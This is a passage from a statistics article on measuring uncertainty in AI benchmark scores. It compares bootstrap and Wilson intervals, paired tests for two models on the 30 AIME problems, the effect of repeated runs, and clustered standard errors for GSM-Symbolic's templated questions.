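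For right-or-wrong answers, the synthetic data used 12 true pass rates: 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 80%, 90%, 92%, 95% and 98%. Arawjo generated 2,000 data sets for each combination of pass rate and number of questions. The average coverage across pass rates was as follows.

| Interval, synthetic data | n = 15 | n = 30 | n = 50 | n = 80 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 69.4% | 79.7% | 87.8% | 90.4% | 91.4% |
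| BCa | 67.8% | 79.2% | 87.9% | 91.2% | 92.9% |
| Studentised | 59.8% | 74.0% | 77.2% | 84.1% | 87.5% |
| Smooth | 72.2% | 83.6% | 89.8% | 92.4% | 94.2% |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 95.9% | 95.2% | 96.0% | 94.6% |

With 12 pass rates and 2,000 data sets for each, chance error in these averages is at most about 0.3 percentage points, so the gaps between Wilson and the bootstrap are real. A fifth version, the Bayesian bootstrap, gives the questions random weights instead of resampling them. It did only slightly better than the percentile interval, with 71% coverage at 15 questions and 93% at 100.

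Perfect scores and zero scores again cause most of the shortfall on the smallest samples. At a pass rate of 98%, a model has a 74% chance of a perfect score on 15 questions. Averaged over the 12 pass rates, about 27% of 15-question data sets are all correct or all wrong, so coverage cannot exceed 73%. The percentile interval comes close to that limit, at 69%. At 100 questions, only about 2% of data sets are all correct or all wrong, and the remaining shortfall comes mainly from the skewed distribution near 0% and 100%.

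The bootstrap corrections help least on small samples, where undercoverage is worst. The BCa interval is no better than the percentile interval until there are about 80 questions, and the studentised interval has the lowest coverage at every sample size, despite its theoretical advantages.

Over the whole synthetic test, Wilson's intervals contained the truth 95% of the time and the smooth bootstrap's 85%, even though Wilson's were slightly narrower on average, at 20.9 percentage points against 21.3. Wilson gives a wide interval for a perfect score, where the smooth bootstrap gives none. Arawjo also reports the interval score, which is an interval's width plus 40 times the distance by which it misses the true value. The percentile interval averaged 43.6 points, of which 25.2 came from misses, while Wilson averaged 24.4, with 3.5 from misses.

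### Why the bootstrap did better on real evaluations

Arawjo repeated the test on real results from two sources. The first was OpenEval, a collection of model outputs. The study used 15 model-benchmark pairs from it, ten of which had right-or-wrong scores. For the second, Arawjo ran six models on nine benchmarks, including the school mathematics test GSM8K, leaving out one model-benchmark pair. The simulation then drew small random subsets of questions and treated the model's average on the full benchmark as its true accuracy.

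| Interval, real evaluations | n = 15 | n = 30 | n = 50 | n = 80 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 85.5% | 90.9% | 93.6% | 94.9% | 95.3% |
| BCa | 83.2% | 90.7% | 93.9% | 95.2% | 95.9% |
| Studentised | 73.2% | 85.6% | 91.6% | 94.3% | 95.5% |
| Smooth | 87.6% | 93.3% | 94.7% | 96.0% | 96.5% |
| Wilson | 96.1% | 95.6% | 95.8% | 96.1% | 96.2% |

With 15 questions, the percentile interval's coverage is 16 points higher on the real data than on the synthetic data, most likely because the mix of accuracies differs. Seven of the 12 synthetic pass rates lie within ten points of 0% or 100%, where perfect scores and zero scores are common. Arawjo chose these rates to find out where methods fail. The real models' accuracies seem to have been mostly less extreme. For a given number of questions, the Wilson interval is widest at 50% accuracy, and its average width was 24.6 points on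 the real data and 20.9 on the synthetic data.

Sampling from finite benchmarks may also have raised every method's coverage. If the simulation drew each subset without repeating a question, a subset of 100 from a benchmark of 500 would include a fifth of the questions that define the true accuracy, so its score would tend to be closer to the true accuracy than the formulas assume. This would fit Wilson's figures, which are all slightly above 95%.

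Both tables average over many accuracies, so an analyst can't use them to predict coverage for a particular model. With 100 questions, the percentile interval's exact coverage is 96% if the true accuracy is 50%, and 87% if it is 98%. Nearly all the misses at 98% come from perfect scores, which happen 13% of the time. For a strong model on an easy benchmark, the synthetic results are the better guide.

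### Should analysts avoid the bootstrap below 100 questions?

Arawjo strongly advises against using bootstrap intervals on fewer than 100 questions, contrary to common practice. Arawjo notes that guidelines for software engineering researchers suggest bootstrap comparisons, and that an earlier recommendation to human–computer interaction researchers favoured bootstrap intervals. *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (2026), which proposes a procedure for testing AI products, computes a 95% interval from test results using 1,000 resamples. It describes the bootstrap as simulating the collection of new samples from the original test set. This is accurate, but a reader could easily mistake the 1,000 simulated samples for new evidence.

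For plain accuracy, there is a strong case for following Arawjo's advice and using the Wilson interval. Its coverage was at least as close to 95% as that of the percentile bootstrap interval at every sample size in the synthetic test, and it needs no random numbers. The percentile bootstrap can also produce an interval with zero width, and it has no advantage here that makes up for that risk.

The limit of 100 is only approximate. On the real evaluations, the percentile interval's coverage was already within a percentage point of 95% at 80 questions, but on the synthetic data it was still almost four points short at 100. For a score of 50 out of 100, the percentile interval is 40% to 60% and the Wilson interval is 40.4% to 59.6%, so a published bootstrap interval needs no correction. For 98 out of 100, the percentile interval is 95% to 100% and the Wilson interval is 93.0% to 99.4%, so switching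 to Wilson raises the highest error rate in the interval from 5% to 7%. As with the Wald interval, reliability depends more on the number of mistakes than on the number of questions. Readers who doubt a published bootstrap interval for accuracy can usually replace it with a Wilson interval without the original data, because the Wilson formula needs only the score and the number of questions.

The methods perform more similarly on scores with partial credit. On synthetic scores between 0 and 1, the percentile interval's coverage rose from 86% at 15 questions to 94% at 100. On ratings from 1 to 5, it rose from 92% to 95%. Arawjo writes that only the smooth bootstrap holds 95% coverage on both kinds of data, but the results for single scores only partly support this. The smooth bootstrap's coverage on synthetic scores between 0 and 1 was 89% at 15 questions and didn't reach 95% until 80, while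 on ratings the studentised interval also stayed above 95% at every size. For these data, evalstats instead uses an interval that stretches the scale near its ends, applies Student's t-distribution on the stretched scale and converts the result back. Its average coverage was between 95% and 96% at all five sizes on both kinds of data.

### Where the bootstrap earns its place

Efron first demonstrated the bootstrap on the median. The jackknife, an older resampling method, gives a wrong standard error for the median however large the sample, while the bootstrap's estimate approaches the correct value as the sample grows. In a small test with 13 observations per sample, the bootstrap's average estimate of the median's error was 1.01, compared with a true value of 0.95.

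A more common case in AI evaluation is the F1 score, which researchers use when a model has to find rare items, such as harmful messages. F1 combines recall, the share of the rare items that the model finds, with precision, the share of the items it flags that are correct:

$$F1=\frac{2\times \text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

The Wilson formula does not apply to F1 scores, because an F1 score isn't a share of a fixed number of questions. The bootstrap does apply, but it is less reliable with small samples. Anglin simulated F1 scores where 10% of texts belonged to the category of interest. With 30 to 100 texts, the percentile interval rarely reached even 90% coverage, and with 100 to 300 it often stayed below 95%. A sample of 30 texts contains only about three from that category, so it provides much less information about recall than its size suggests.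 Adding one invented text of each kind (a correct detection, a false alarm, a miss and a correct rejection) brought coverage to about 95% or above in almost every case.

The bootstrap also works for complicated designs if the resampling matches how the data arose. To compare two models on the same questions, the analyst draws questions and keeps both models' answers to each one together. If questions are related, the analyst draws whole clusters of them, and if the benchmark has fixed difficulty levels, the analyst draws within each level. Resampling that doesn't match the design can cause worse errors than any of the small-sample errors above. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) reports simulations in which agents repeat each computer task in several configurations of several scenarios. Resampling only the runs gave an interval with 17% coverage. Resampling the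 configurations as well raised coverage to 56%, and adding the scenarios raised it to 95%.

evalstats itself uses the bootstrap when an analyst wants to compare models on accuracy and cost together, since the uncertainty in the two measures has to come from the same resamples.

Larger samples remove most of the objections. Hesterberg (2015), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, concludes that percentile intervals are less accurate than ordinary t-intervals in small samples but more accurate in larger ones. A t-interval is always symmetric around the average, so it fits poorly when a few very large values dominate, as they can in measures of cost or running time. A percentile interval can extend further on one side. In a longer version of the article (2014), Hesterberg warns that the textbook minimum of 30 observations for a t-interval is far too low and suggests 5,000 instead.

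## Thirty AIME problems: two models on the same questions

One of the most widely quoted AI benchmarks has only 30 questions. They come from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number. The organisers set two 15-problem papers each year, and AI developers usually combine them. Each problem is then worth 3.3 percentage points, yet developers often use AIME scores to argue that one model or training method beats another by five or ten points.

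Both models have normally answered the same 30 problems, so the comparison is paired. The analyst needs to know how much the scores vary from run to run, how much of the remaining error the two models share, and how large a lead must be before chance is a poor explanation.

### How far a score moves between runs

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) gave nine small open models the 2024 AIME problems 20 times each. They changed only the random seed, which fixes the random choices a model makes while writing its answer. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds on their benchmarks, with the largest variation on AIME.

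The upper figure, 15 points, is too large for an ordinary standard deviation. If a model's answers to 30 problems are independent, the standard deviation between runs cannot exceed 9.1 points, a limit reached when the model has a 50% chance of solving each problem. The 15 points may be the difference between a model's best and worst runs. In the researchers' later table, with ten runs per model, the largest standard deviation on AIME 2024 is 8.9 points and most are between 3 and 7.

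Larger models vary about as much. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares two Microsoft reasoning models with competitors across 50 runs on AIME 2025. Accuracy in single runs ranged from 30% to 70% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and from 70% to 100% for OpenAI's o3-mini. Smoothed curves probably exaggerate these ranges a little, since 30% is 3.7 standard deviations below the DeepSeek model's average of 51.5%.

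The Microsoft researchers also warn that two averages of five runs can differ by 5 to 10 points for the same model. This fits their standard deviations. If a single run has a standard deviation of 5.8 points, an average of five has a standard error of 2.6 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 3.7. About one pair in 20 would then differ by more than 7 points.

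### The paired standard error

Let aᵢ be 1 if model A answers question i correctly and 0 if it does not, and let bᵢ be the same for model B. The gap between the two scores is the average of the differences dᵢ = aᵢ − bᵢ. Its standard error is

$$SE_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(d)}{n}}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(d)=\operatorname{Var}(a)+\operatorname{Var}(b)-2\operatorname{Cov}(a,b).$$

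The first two terms are the variance for an independent comparison. The covariance is positive when the models tend to get the same questions right, so it makes the error smaller.

Suppose that model A's chance of answering question i correctly is m_A + hᵢ and model B's is m_B + hᵢ. The shared term hᵢ is positive for easy questions and negative for hard ones. Subtracting one chance from the other removes hᵢ and leaves m_A − m_B on every question. Question difficulty is only partly shared between real models, so only part of the data noise cancels. The luck in the models' answers does not cancel, because each model answers separately.

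For right-or-wrong answers, the standard error depends only on the discordant questions, those that exactly one model answers correctly. If A alone is right on u questions and B alone on v, then

$$SE_{\text{paired}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{u+v-\frac{(u-v)^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose A solves 21 of the 30 problems and B solves 15, and A solves every problem that B does. The models then differ on six problems. A leads by 20 percentage points, with a paired standard error of 7.3 points, whereas the formula for independent scores gives 12.4.

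The same formula settles the example of two models that score 18 and 21 out of 30. If the discordant questions split 3 to 0, the paired standard error is 5.5 points. If they split 5 to 2, it is 8.6. At about 8 to 5, the models agree no more often than chance would predict, and pairing brings almost no gain over the independent figure of 12.2. To tell these cases apart, a reader needs the paired standard error, which Miller asks developers to publish, or the correlation r between the two models' question scores, which is enough to calculate it:

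$$SE_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2-2r\,SE_A\,SE_B}.$$

### McNemar's test

With six discordant questions, the normal curve is a poor guide to significance. McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, works directly from the counts. A question that both models solve, or that neither solves, contains no evidence about which is better. If the models are equally accurate, each discordant question is as likely to favour A as B, like the toss of a fair coin. The test asks how often m = u + v fair tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed result. If w is the larger of u and v, the exact p-value is

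$$p_{\text{exact}}=2\sum_{i=w}^{m}\binom{m}{i}\left(\frac12\right)^m.$$

For a 6 to 0 split, the exact test gives a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 0.031. For 5 to 0 it is 0.0625, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. With one run per model, the smallest lead that can be significant is therefore six problems, or 20 points, and only if B solves nothing that A misses. If B solves one such problem and the split is 6 to 1, the seven discordant questions give 2 × (7 + 1)/128, or 0.125.

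The exact test is cautious because the possible p-values are far apart. With six discordant questions, the next value after 0.031 is 0.22, so a test at the 5% level really operates at 3.1%. The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed split:

$$p_{\text{mid}}=p_{\text{exact}}-\binom{m}{w}\left(\frac12\right)^m.$$

For a 5 to 0 split, the mid-p value is 0.0625 − 0.031 = 0.031, so a lead of five problems, or 17 points, can be significant. However, mid-p doesn't guarantee a false positive rate of at most 5%. When two equally accurate models have exactly five discordant questions, one model will get all five right 6.25% of the time, and mid-p would call each of these results significant.

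That excess seems to matter little in practice. In Arawjo's simulations of binary comparisons, mid-p gave false positives 1.5% of the time with 30 questions, and the exact test 0.7%. Across all sample sizes, mid-p detected 33% of the real differences and the exact test 28%. Mid-p's false-positive rate reached 7.7% in the worst scenario, but each scenario was repeated only 300 times, so a true rate of 5% could appear that high by chance in one of many scenarios. Mid-p is the better default for 30 questions, but the exact test is better when the false-positive rate must never exceed 5%.

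The 10-point gap between 18 and 21 correct is not statistically significant under any version of the test. Even the most favourable split, 3 to 0, has an exact p-value of 0.25 and a mid-p value of 0.125.

### Intervals for the lead

A p-value doesn't show how large the lead might be, but a paired bootstrap can estimate a range. The analyst puts both models' results for each question in one row, repeatedly resamples the 30 rows, and takes a percentile interval of the resulting accuracy gaps. Resampling each model's answers separately would ignore that both models answered the same questions, so differences in question difficulty would add to the estimated error.

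Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows how much this link matters on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. The example compares two versions of a model that were trained differently from the same saved state. An unpaired bootstrap showed no meaningful difference between them, but when both results for each task were kept together, the better version led by 1.7 standard errors.

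The bootstrap remains unreliable on small samples even when the data are paired. After a 6 to 0 split, no resample can contain a question that B alone solved. The number of A's wins in a resample follows a binomial distribution with 30 draws and a probability of 0.2, so the interval runs from 7 to 37 points. After a 4 to 0 split, the bootstrap interval still excludes zero, even though the exact p-value is 0.125. If the models agree on every question, the interval has zero width. In Arawjo's synthetic paired data, which included many lopsided splits, the percentile bootstrap's coverage averaged only 76% at 30 questions, but it was 91% on samples from real evaluations.

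The statisticians Douglas Bonett and Robert Price proposed an interval that repairs this with two invented questions, one that only A solves and one that only B solves:

$$\tilde p_A=\frac{u+1}{n+2}, \qquad \tilde p_B=\frac{v+1}{n+2},$$

$$(\tilde p_A-\tilde p_B)\;\pm\;1.96\sqrt{\frac{\tilde p_A+\tilde p_B-(\tilde p_A-\tilde p_B)^2}{n+2}}.$$

For a 6 to 0 split on 30 questions, the adjusted shares are 7/32 and 1/32. The interval is centred on their difference, 6/32, or 18.8 points. The term under the square root is (0.25 − 0.035)/32 = 0.0067, so the standard error is 8.2 points and the interval runs from 2.7 to 34.8 points. A is probably better than B on problems of this kind, but its advantage could be as small as one problem in 30 or as large as one in three.

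| A alone right | B alone right | Lead | Exact p | Mid-p | Bonett-Price interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 16.7 points | 0.063 | 0.031 | 0.4 to 30.9 |
| 6 | 1 | 16.7 points | 0.125 | 0.070 | −1.9 to 33.2 |
| 6 | 0 | 20 points | 0.031 | 0.016 | 2.7 to 34.8 |
| 7 | 1 | 20 points | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.5 to 37.0 |
| 9 | 3 | 20 points | 0.146 | 0.092 | −3.2 to 40.7 |
| 15 | 9 | 20 points | 0.307 | 0.230 | −11.8 to 49.3 |

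The last four rows all show a 20-point lead, with exact p-values from 0.03 to 0.31. The interval excludes zero in every row where mid-p is below 0.05 and in no others. Such agreement is one reason Arawjo uses the two methods together in evalstats. The Wilcoxon test, a common alternative, was slightly more powerful but disagreed with the Bonett-Price interval about three times as often as mid-p did.

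Bowyer and colleagues take a Bayesian approach to the same problem. Their statistical model gives each question a hidden score for each AI model, and an AI model answers correctly when its score is above zero. The two scores are correlated, so both AI models tend to get hard questions wrong. The prior is uniform for both accuracies and favours a moderate positive correlation, about one third on average. The method draws 10,000 combinations of two accuracies and a correlation from this prior and weights each by how probable it makes the results. The weighted combinations give an interval for the difference in accuracy. They also give the probability that A is more accurate than B, which a confidence interval cannot provide.

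In their simulation, this interval had close to its stated coverage at every sample size. However, the data came from the same distributions as the prior, as in their main test of single scores. Arawjo's 2026 simulations compared this interval with the Bonett-Price interval on data from other distributions.

| Synthetic paired data, 15 to 100 questions | Bonett-Price | Bayesian paired |
|---|---|---|
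| Average coverage | 97.9% | 97.4% |
| Coverage in the worst scenario | 91.7% | 89.0% |
| False positives | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| Real differences detected | 20.4% | 24.4% |
| Average width | 26.1 points | 26.7 points |

Arawjo prefers the Bonett-Price interval for its worst-case coverage and its lower rate of false positives. The advantage is small, and each worst-case figure comes from 300 repetitions, with a standard error of nearly two points. The Bayesian interval also detected more of the real differences, and on real evaluation data the two methods' overall scores for width and misses were almost identical. Bonett-Price is still the better default because anyone can calculate it from two counts. The Bayesian interval is worth the extra work for a reader who wants the probability that one model is better.

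### Data noise and prediction noise

With one run per model, these tests and intervals cover the choice of problems and the luck in the models' answers together. Developers can reduce the second kind of chance by running each model several times. Let K be the number of runs. For one model's average score,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{score})=\frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{data}}+\frac{V_{\text{pred}}}{K}\right),$$

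where V_data is the variance of the model's chance of success from one question to another, and V_pred is the average variance of its answers to the same question. More runs shrink only the second term.

In Miller's example, the questions' chances of being answered correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so V_data is 1/12 and V_pred is 1/6. The variance with K runs is then (1 + 2/K)/3 times the variance with one run. Four runs halve the variance, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds. The standard error falls by 29% with four runs and by at most 42% with more.

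The table applies this to 30 questions. The last column adds a second model of the same kind, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' chances of success. Such a correlation halves the data variance of the gap, from 1/6 to 1/12. (Miller's paper says it removes a third, but his own formula gives a half.)

| Runs per model | Variance of one score, relative to one run | Standard error of one score | Standard error of the paired gap |
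|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 9.1 points | 11.8 points |
| 2 | 67% | 7.5 points | 9.1 points |
| 4 | 50% | 6.5 points | 7.5 points |
| 10 | 40% | 5.8 points | 6.2 points |
| 32 | 35% | 5.4 points | 5.6 points |
| Unlimited | 33% | 5.3 points | 5.3 points |

The split differs for real models, and the Phi-4 report has the figures to estimate it roughly for AIME 2025. The total variance of a single run is about p(1 − p)/30, and the part due to prediction noise is the square of the standard deviation between runs.

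| Model | Average score | Standard deviation between runs | Prediction noise as a share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 51.5% | 5.8 points | 40% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 63.1% | 6.3 points | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.4% | 4.3 points | 27% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 78.0% | 4.6 points | 37% |
| o3-mini-high | 82.5% | 4.9 points | 50% |

Running these models an unlimited number of times would remove between a quarter and a half of the variance of a single-run score, less than in Miller's example. Many AIME problems are either easy for a model or far too hard for it, so its answers vary less from run to run than they would if its chances of solving the problems were evenly spread.

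Extra runs help more when comparing two models than when scoring one. Pairing removes some of the data noise but none of the prediction noise, so prediction noise makes up a larger share of what is left. Wang measured both in more than 100,000 model pairs across many benchmarks and found that prediction noise was usually larger. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the data part of the gap's standard error was typically less than half the prediction part. In the SWE-bench Verified example, averaging each task's results over five successive saved versions of the model raised the lead from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5.

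Pairing and averaging over runs therefore work best together. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two typical models near 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired comparison of single runs. Either technique alone lowers this threshold to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

Wang also suggests, as a rule of thumb for single runs, that the paired standard error of a gap is about the same as the ordinary standard error of one score. At 50% accuracy on 30 questions, that standard error is 9.1 points, so a lead must be about 18 points to be significant. This is between the 17 and 20 points required by the two versions of McNemar's test.

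Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are, as a way to avoid repeated runs. If the chances of success on true-or-false questions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a temperature of zero turns each chance above one half into a certain success and each chance below it into a certain failure. This removes the prediction noise but triples the data variance from 1/12 to 1/4, and more runs can't reduce data variance. Wang found a similar tradeoff on the programming benchmark CRUXEval. Total noise was about the same at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8, but most of it was data noise at 0.2 and prediction noise at 0.8.

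### Why 30 questions run 32 times are not 960 questions

After several runs, a model no longer has a single right or wrong answer to each problem, so McNemar's test does not apply. If A solves a problem in 24 of 32 runs and B solves it in 16, the difference on that problem is 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25. The analyst calculates this difference for each of the 30 problems and finds the standard error from how much the 30 values vary:

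$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar d)^2}.$$

This covers both kinds of noise without separating them, because the variation in the 30 values includes the luck left over after 32 runs. With so few problems, a 95% interval should use a multiplier of 2.05, from Student's t-distribution, instead of 1.96.

Two shortcuts give much smaller standard errors. The first is to treat all 960 answers as independent. In Miller's example, this would give a single model's score a standard error of 1.6 points, instead of the 5.4 that is correct for claims about new problems. The interval would be less than a third as wide as it should be. If a model cannot solve a geometry problem, its 32 wrong answers are only one piece of evidence about how it handles new problems.

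The second shortcut is to divide the standard deviation between runs by the square root of the number of runs, which gives 1.3 points in the same example. This is a correct standard error for the model's accuracy on those 30 problems, but it leaves out data noise. It is also not very precise with few runs, since a standard deviation from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter. Wang shows that the analyst can estimate prediction noise far more precisely from how much the answers vary within each question.

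### Reading published averages

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend running each model at least ten times on benchmarks as small as AIME and reporting the average and standard deviation. They call this averaging "bootstrapping", although it collects new answers instead of resampling old ones. They applied the advice to several models that other groups had made from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B by reinforcement learning, training that rewards correct answers. The table shows each model's lead over the original, with standard errors calculated from the variation over ten runs.

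| Model | Lead on AIME 2024 | Standard error, runs only | Lead on AIME 2025 | Standard error, runs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS2 | 2.6 points | 2.9 | 0.4 points | 2.4 |
| STILL-3 | 6.0 points | 2.3 | 1.7 points | 2.6 |
| FastCuRL | 7.6 points | 2.0 | 4.7 points | 2.0 |
| DeepScaleR | 8.3 points | 2.6 | 8.0 points | 2.1 |

In their opening chart, the researchers compare such improvements with the range of the original model's single runs and conclude that they are not significant because they fall inside it. That comparison is too strict, because an average of ten runs varies much less than a single run. In their fuller analysis, the researchers accept DeepScaleR's improvement as significant, and both of DeepScaleR's leads are more than three standard errors.

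STILL-3 is harder to judge. They found no significant improvement, but its lead on AIME 2024 is 2.6 standard errors if only run-to-run variation is counted. Whether the lead is significant for claims about new problems depends on data noise, which can be estimated from the results for each question but not from averages and standard deviations. If the data noise in the gap were as large as the prediction noise of single runs, the standard error would be 7.7 points and the lead would not be significant. If it were only one sixth as large, as Wang found for the two closely related versions on SWE-bench Verified, the standard error would be 2.6 points and the lead would still be significant.

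Hochlehnert and colleagues also argue that many of these models overfit to the older problems, meaning that training improved their scores on AIME 2024 more than their general ability. FastCuRL is weak evidence for this, because its lead shrank by 2.9 points from AIME 2024 to AIME 2025 and the standard error of that change is also 2.9. LIMR, which another group trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, is much stronger evidence. It beat the original model by 10.0 points on AIME 2024 and trailed it by 0.9 on AIME 2025. That change of 10.9 points is 4.8 standard errors, although the standard error again accounts only for variation between runs and not for the choice of 30 problems in each year.

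The AIME is still a standard test in 2026, usually alongside other contests. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) studies a training method in which a frozen copy of a model is given the worked solution and guides the model's own attempt. The models were tested on AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026 and on the February 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, with each model answering every question eight times. Across three Qwen3 models in their "thinking" mode, average accuracy fell from 53.5% to 50.7% after this training. When the frozen copy worked without thinking mode, accuracy fell to 36.6%.

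The four contests have 120 problems, and each average covers 2,880 answers. Because all three models answered the same problems, the standard error of the 2.8-point fall should be calculated from the change on each problem, averaged over models and runs. Treating the answers as independent gives a standard error of 1.3 points, which makes the fall look significant, but the correct value could be larger or smaller because the comparison is also paired. The 16.9-point fall is much less likely to be due to chance. Its standard error would be 6.3 points even with a single answer per problem and no benefit from pairing.

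Training also introduces chance, which collecting more answers would not remove. By default, Li and colleagues train each model with one fixed random seed, and another seed could produce a slightly better or worse model. To learn whether the training method helps, and not only whether this particular model improved, someone would have to repeat the training as well as the test.

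## GSM-Symbolic: 5,000 questions made from 100 templates

Researchers can enlarge a benchmark with little effort by writing new versions of its questions. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) did this with GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They turned 100 of its test problems into templates, in which a program can change the names and numbers without changing the steps of the solution. They filled each template 50 times to produce 5,000 questions, arranged as 50 sets of 100, with one variant of every template in each set.

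The researchers tested 25 models on the variants and on the 100 original problems. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, scored 88% on the originals and averaged 82.1% on the variants. The older Phi-2 fell from 53% to 41.4%, and GPT-4o from 95% to 94.9%. Scores also differed between sets of variants, and Phi-3.5-mini's best and worst were around 15 points apart. A further version, GSM-NoOp, added an irrelevant clause to each problem, which reduced GPT-4o's accuracy to 63.1%. The researchers suggested that the original problems had leaked into the models' training data. They also hypothesised that the models copy patterns from training and cannot reason logically.

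Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) reanalysed the published averages and disputed much of this. A revised version, *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, appeared in the blog track of ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. The dispute is largely about how much evidence 5,000 related questions provide.

### Clusters and the effective number of questions

The 50 variants of a template form a cluster, a group of related questions. A model that cannot work out the steps of a problem will fail most of its variants, so the fiftieth variant adds little information beyond the first few.

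Suppose a model's accuracy is 80%. If its 5,000 answers were independent, the standard error would be 0.6 points. If the variants of a template always succeeded or failed together, the model would in effect have answered 100 questions, and the standard error would be 4 points. The clustered standard error, which Miller recommends for such benchmarks, covers both cases and everything between them. Let s be the score on question i in cluster c, and s̄ the average of all n scores:

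$$SE_{\text{clustered}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)\Big)^2}.$$

The analyst adds up the deviations from the average within each cluster, then squares each cluster's total. When variants succeed or fail together, these totals are large. A template with 50 right answers has a total deviation of 50 × 0.2 = 10, and one with 50 wrong answers has 50 × −0.8 = −40. With 80 templates of the first kind and 20 of the second, the squares add up to 40,000. The square root is 200, and dividing by 5,000 gives the 4 points. If the answers within each cluster were unrelated, their deviations would mostly cancel, and the formula would give about 0.6 points.

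How far a benchmark lies between the two extremes depends on the correlation ρ between two answers from the same cluster. It is 0 for unrelated answers and 1 for answers that always agree. With clusters of equal size m, the effective sample size, meaning the number of independent questions that would give the same standard error, is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

Mirzadeh and colleagues did not publish the models' answers to individual questions, but their averages are enough for a rough estimate of ρ. Every set contains the same 100 templates, so differences in difficulty between templates can't make one set's score differ from another's. The standard deviation between sets therefore reflects only the variation within templates, and the rest of the variance, p(1 − p), must lie between templates:

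$$\rho \approx 1-\frac{100\times SD_{\text{sets}}^2}{p(1-p)}.$$

| Model | Average on variants | Standard deviation between sets | Estimated ρ | Effective questions | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 41.4% | 3.6 points | 0.48 | 200 | 3.4 points |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 | 30.5% | 3.5 points | 0.43 | 230 | 3.1 points |
| Phi-3-medium | 82.5% | 2.9 points | 0.43 | 220 | 2.5 points |
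| Phi-3.5-mini | 82.1% | 3.4 points | 0.22 | 420 | 1.9 points |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 88.3% | 2.6 points | 0.37 | 260 | 2.0 points |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 1.9 points | 0.28 | 340 | 1.2 points |

A standard deviation estimated from 50 sets is uncertain by about 10%, which makes these correlations uncertain by 0.1 to 0.15. Even so, the 5,000 questions provide only as much evidence about new problems of this kind as a few hundred independent ones would.

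Using more than fifty variants per template would barely reduce the standard error. At 80% accuracy and a correlation of 0.4 between variants of the same template, the standard error is 4.0 points with one variant per template, 2.7 with ten and 2.6 with fifty. An unlimited number would only reduce it to 2.5, while doubling the number of templates to 200, with fifty variants each, would reduce it to 1.8. Extra variants, like repeated runs of the 30 AIME problems, have limited benefit because they don't add new kinds of problem.

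### Should all 50 sets have given the same score?

Mirzadeh and colleagues were struck that scores varied between sets at all, because the reasoning steps stay the same when only names and values change. They interpreted the variation as a sign of fragile reasoning.

Ivanova and colleagues first asked how much variation chance alone would produce. On 100 independent questions, a model with 82.1% accuracy has a standard error of 3.8 points, so the best and worst of 50 sets should be about 17 points apart. Phi-3.5-mini's best and worst scores were about 15 points apart. The reanalysis uses Wilson intervals for this comparison. Llama3-8b-instruct solved 74 of the 100 original questions, which gives an interval from 65% to 82%, and its scores on the 50 sets ranged from about 69% to 81%. The models varied less than independent questions would predict, which Ivanova and colleagues attribute to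 correlation between answers from the same template.

In the revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that this is the wrong baseline. They argue that a true reasoner would solve either every variant of a template or none, which would mean a correlation of 1 and the same score on all 50 sets. The estimates above are well below 1, so the models don't meet this standard, but neither would a careful student who sometimes makes arithmetic mistakes. When Ivanova and colleagues gave two of the models plain addition problems, accuracy fell as the numbers got longer. Variation between sets is therefore weak evidence about reasoning, because a model could choose the right steps every time and still score differently from set to set through arithmetic errors.

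The same objection applies to the finding that scores vary more on harder problems. When questions have one or two extra clauses, accuracy drops towards 50%, where the variance p(1 − p) is greatest. This explains why scores vary more, but not the full increase. With two extra clauses, Phi-3.5-mini averaged 44.8% with a standard deviation of 6.3 points between sets, while sets of 100 independent questions would give at most 5.0. Smaller sets could produce a standard deviation that large, but the paper reports 100 questions per set for every version.

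### Did the models do worse on the variants?

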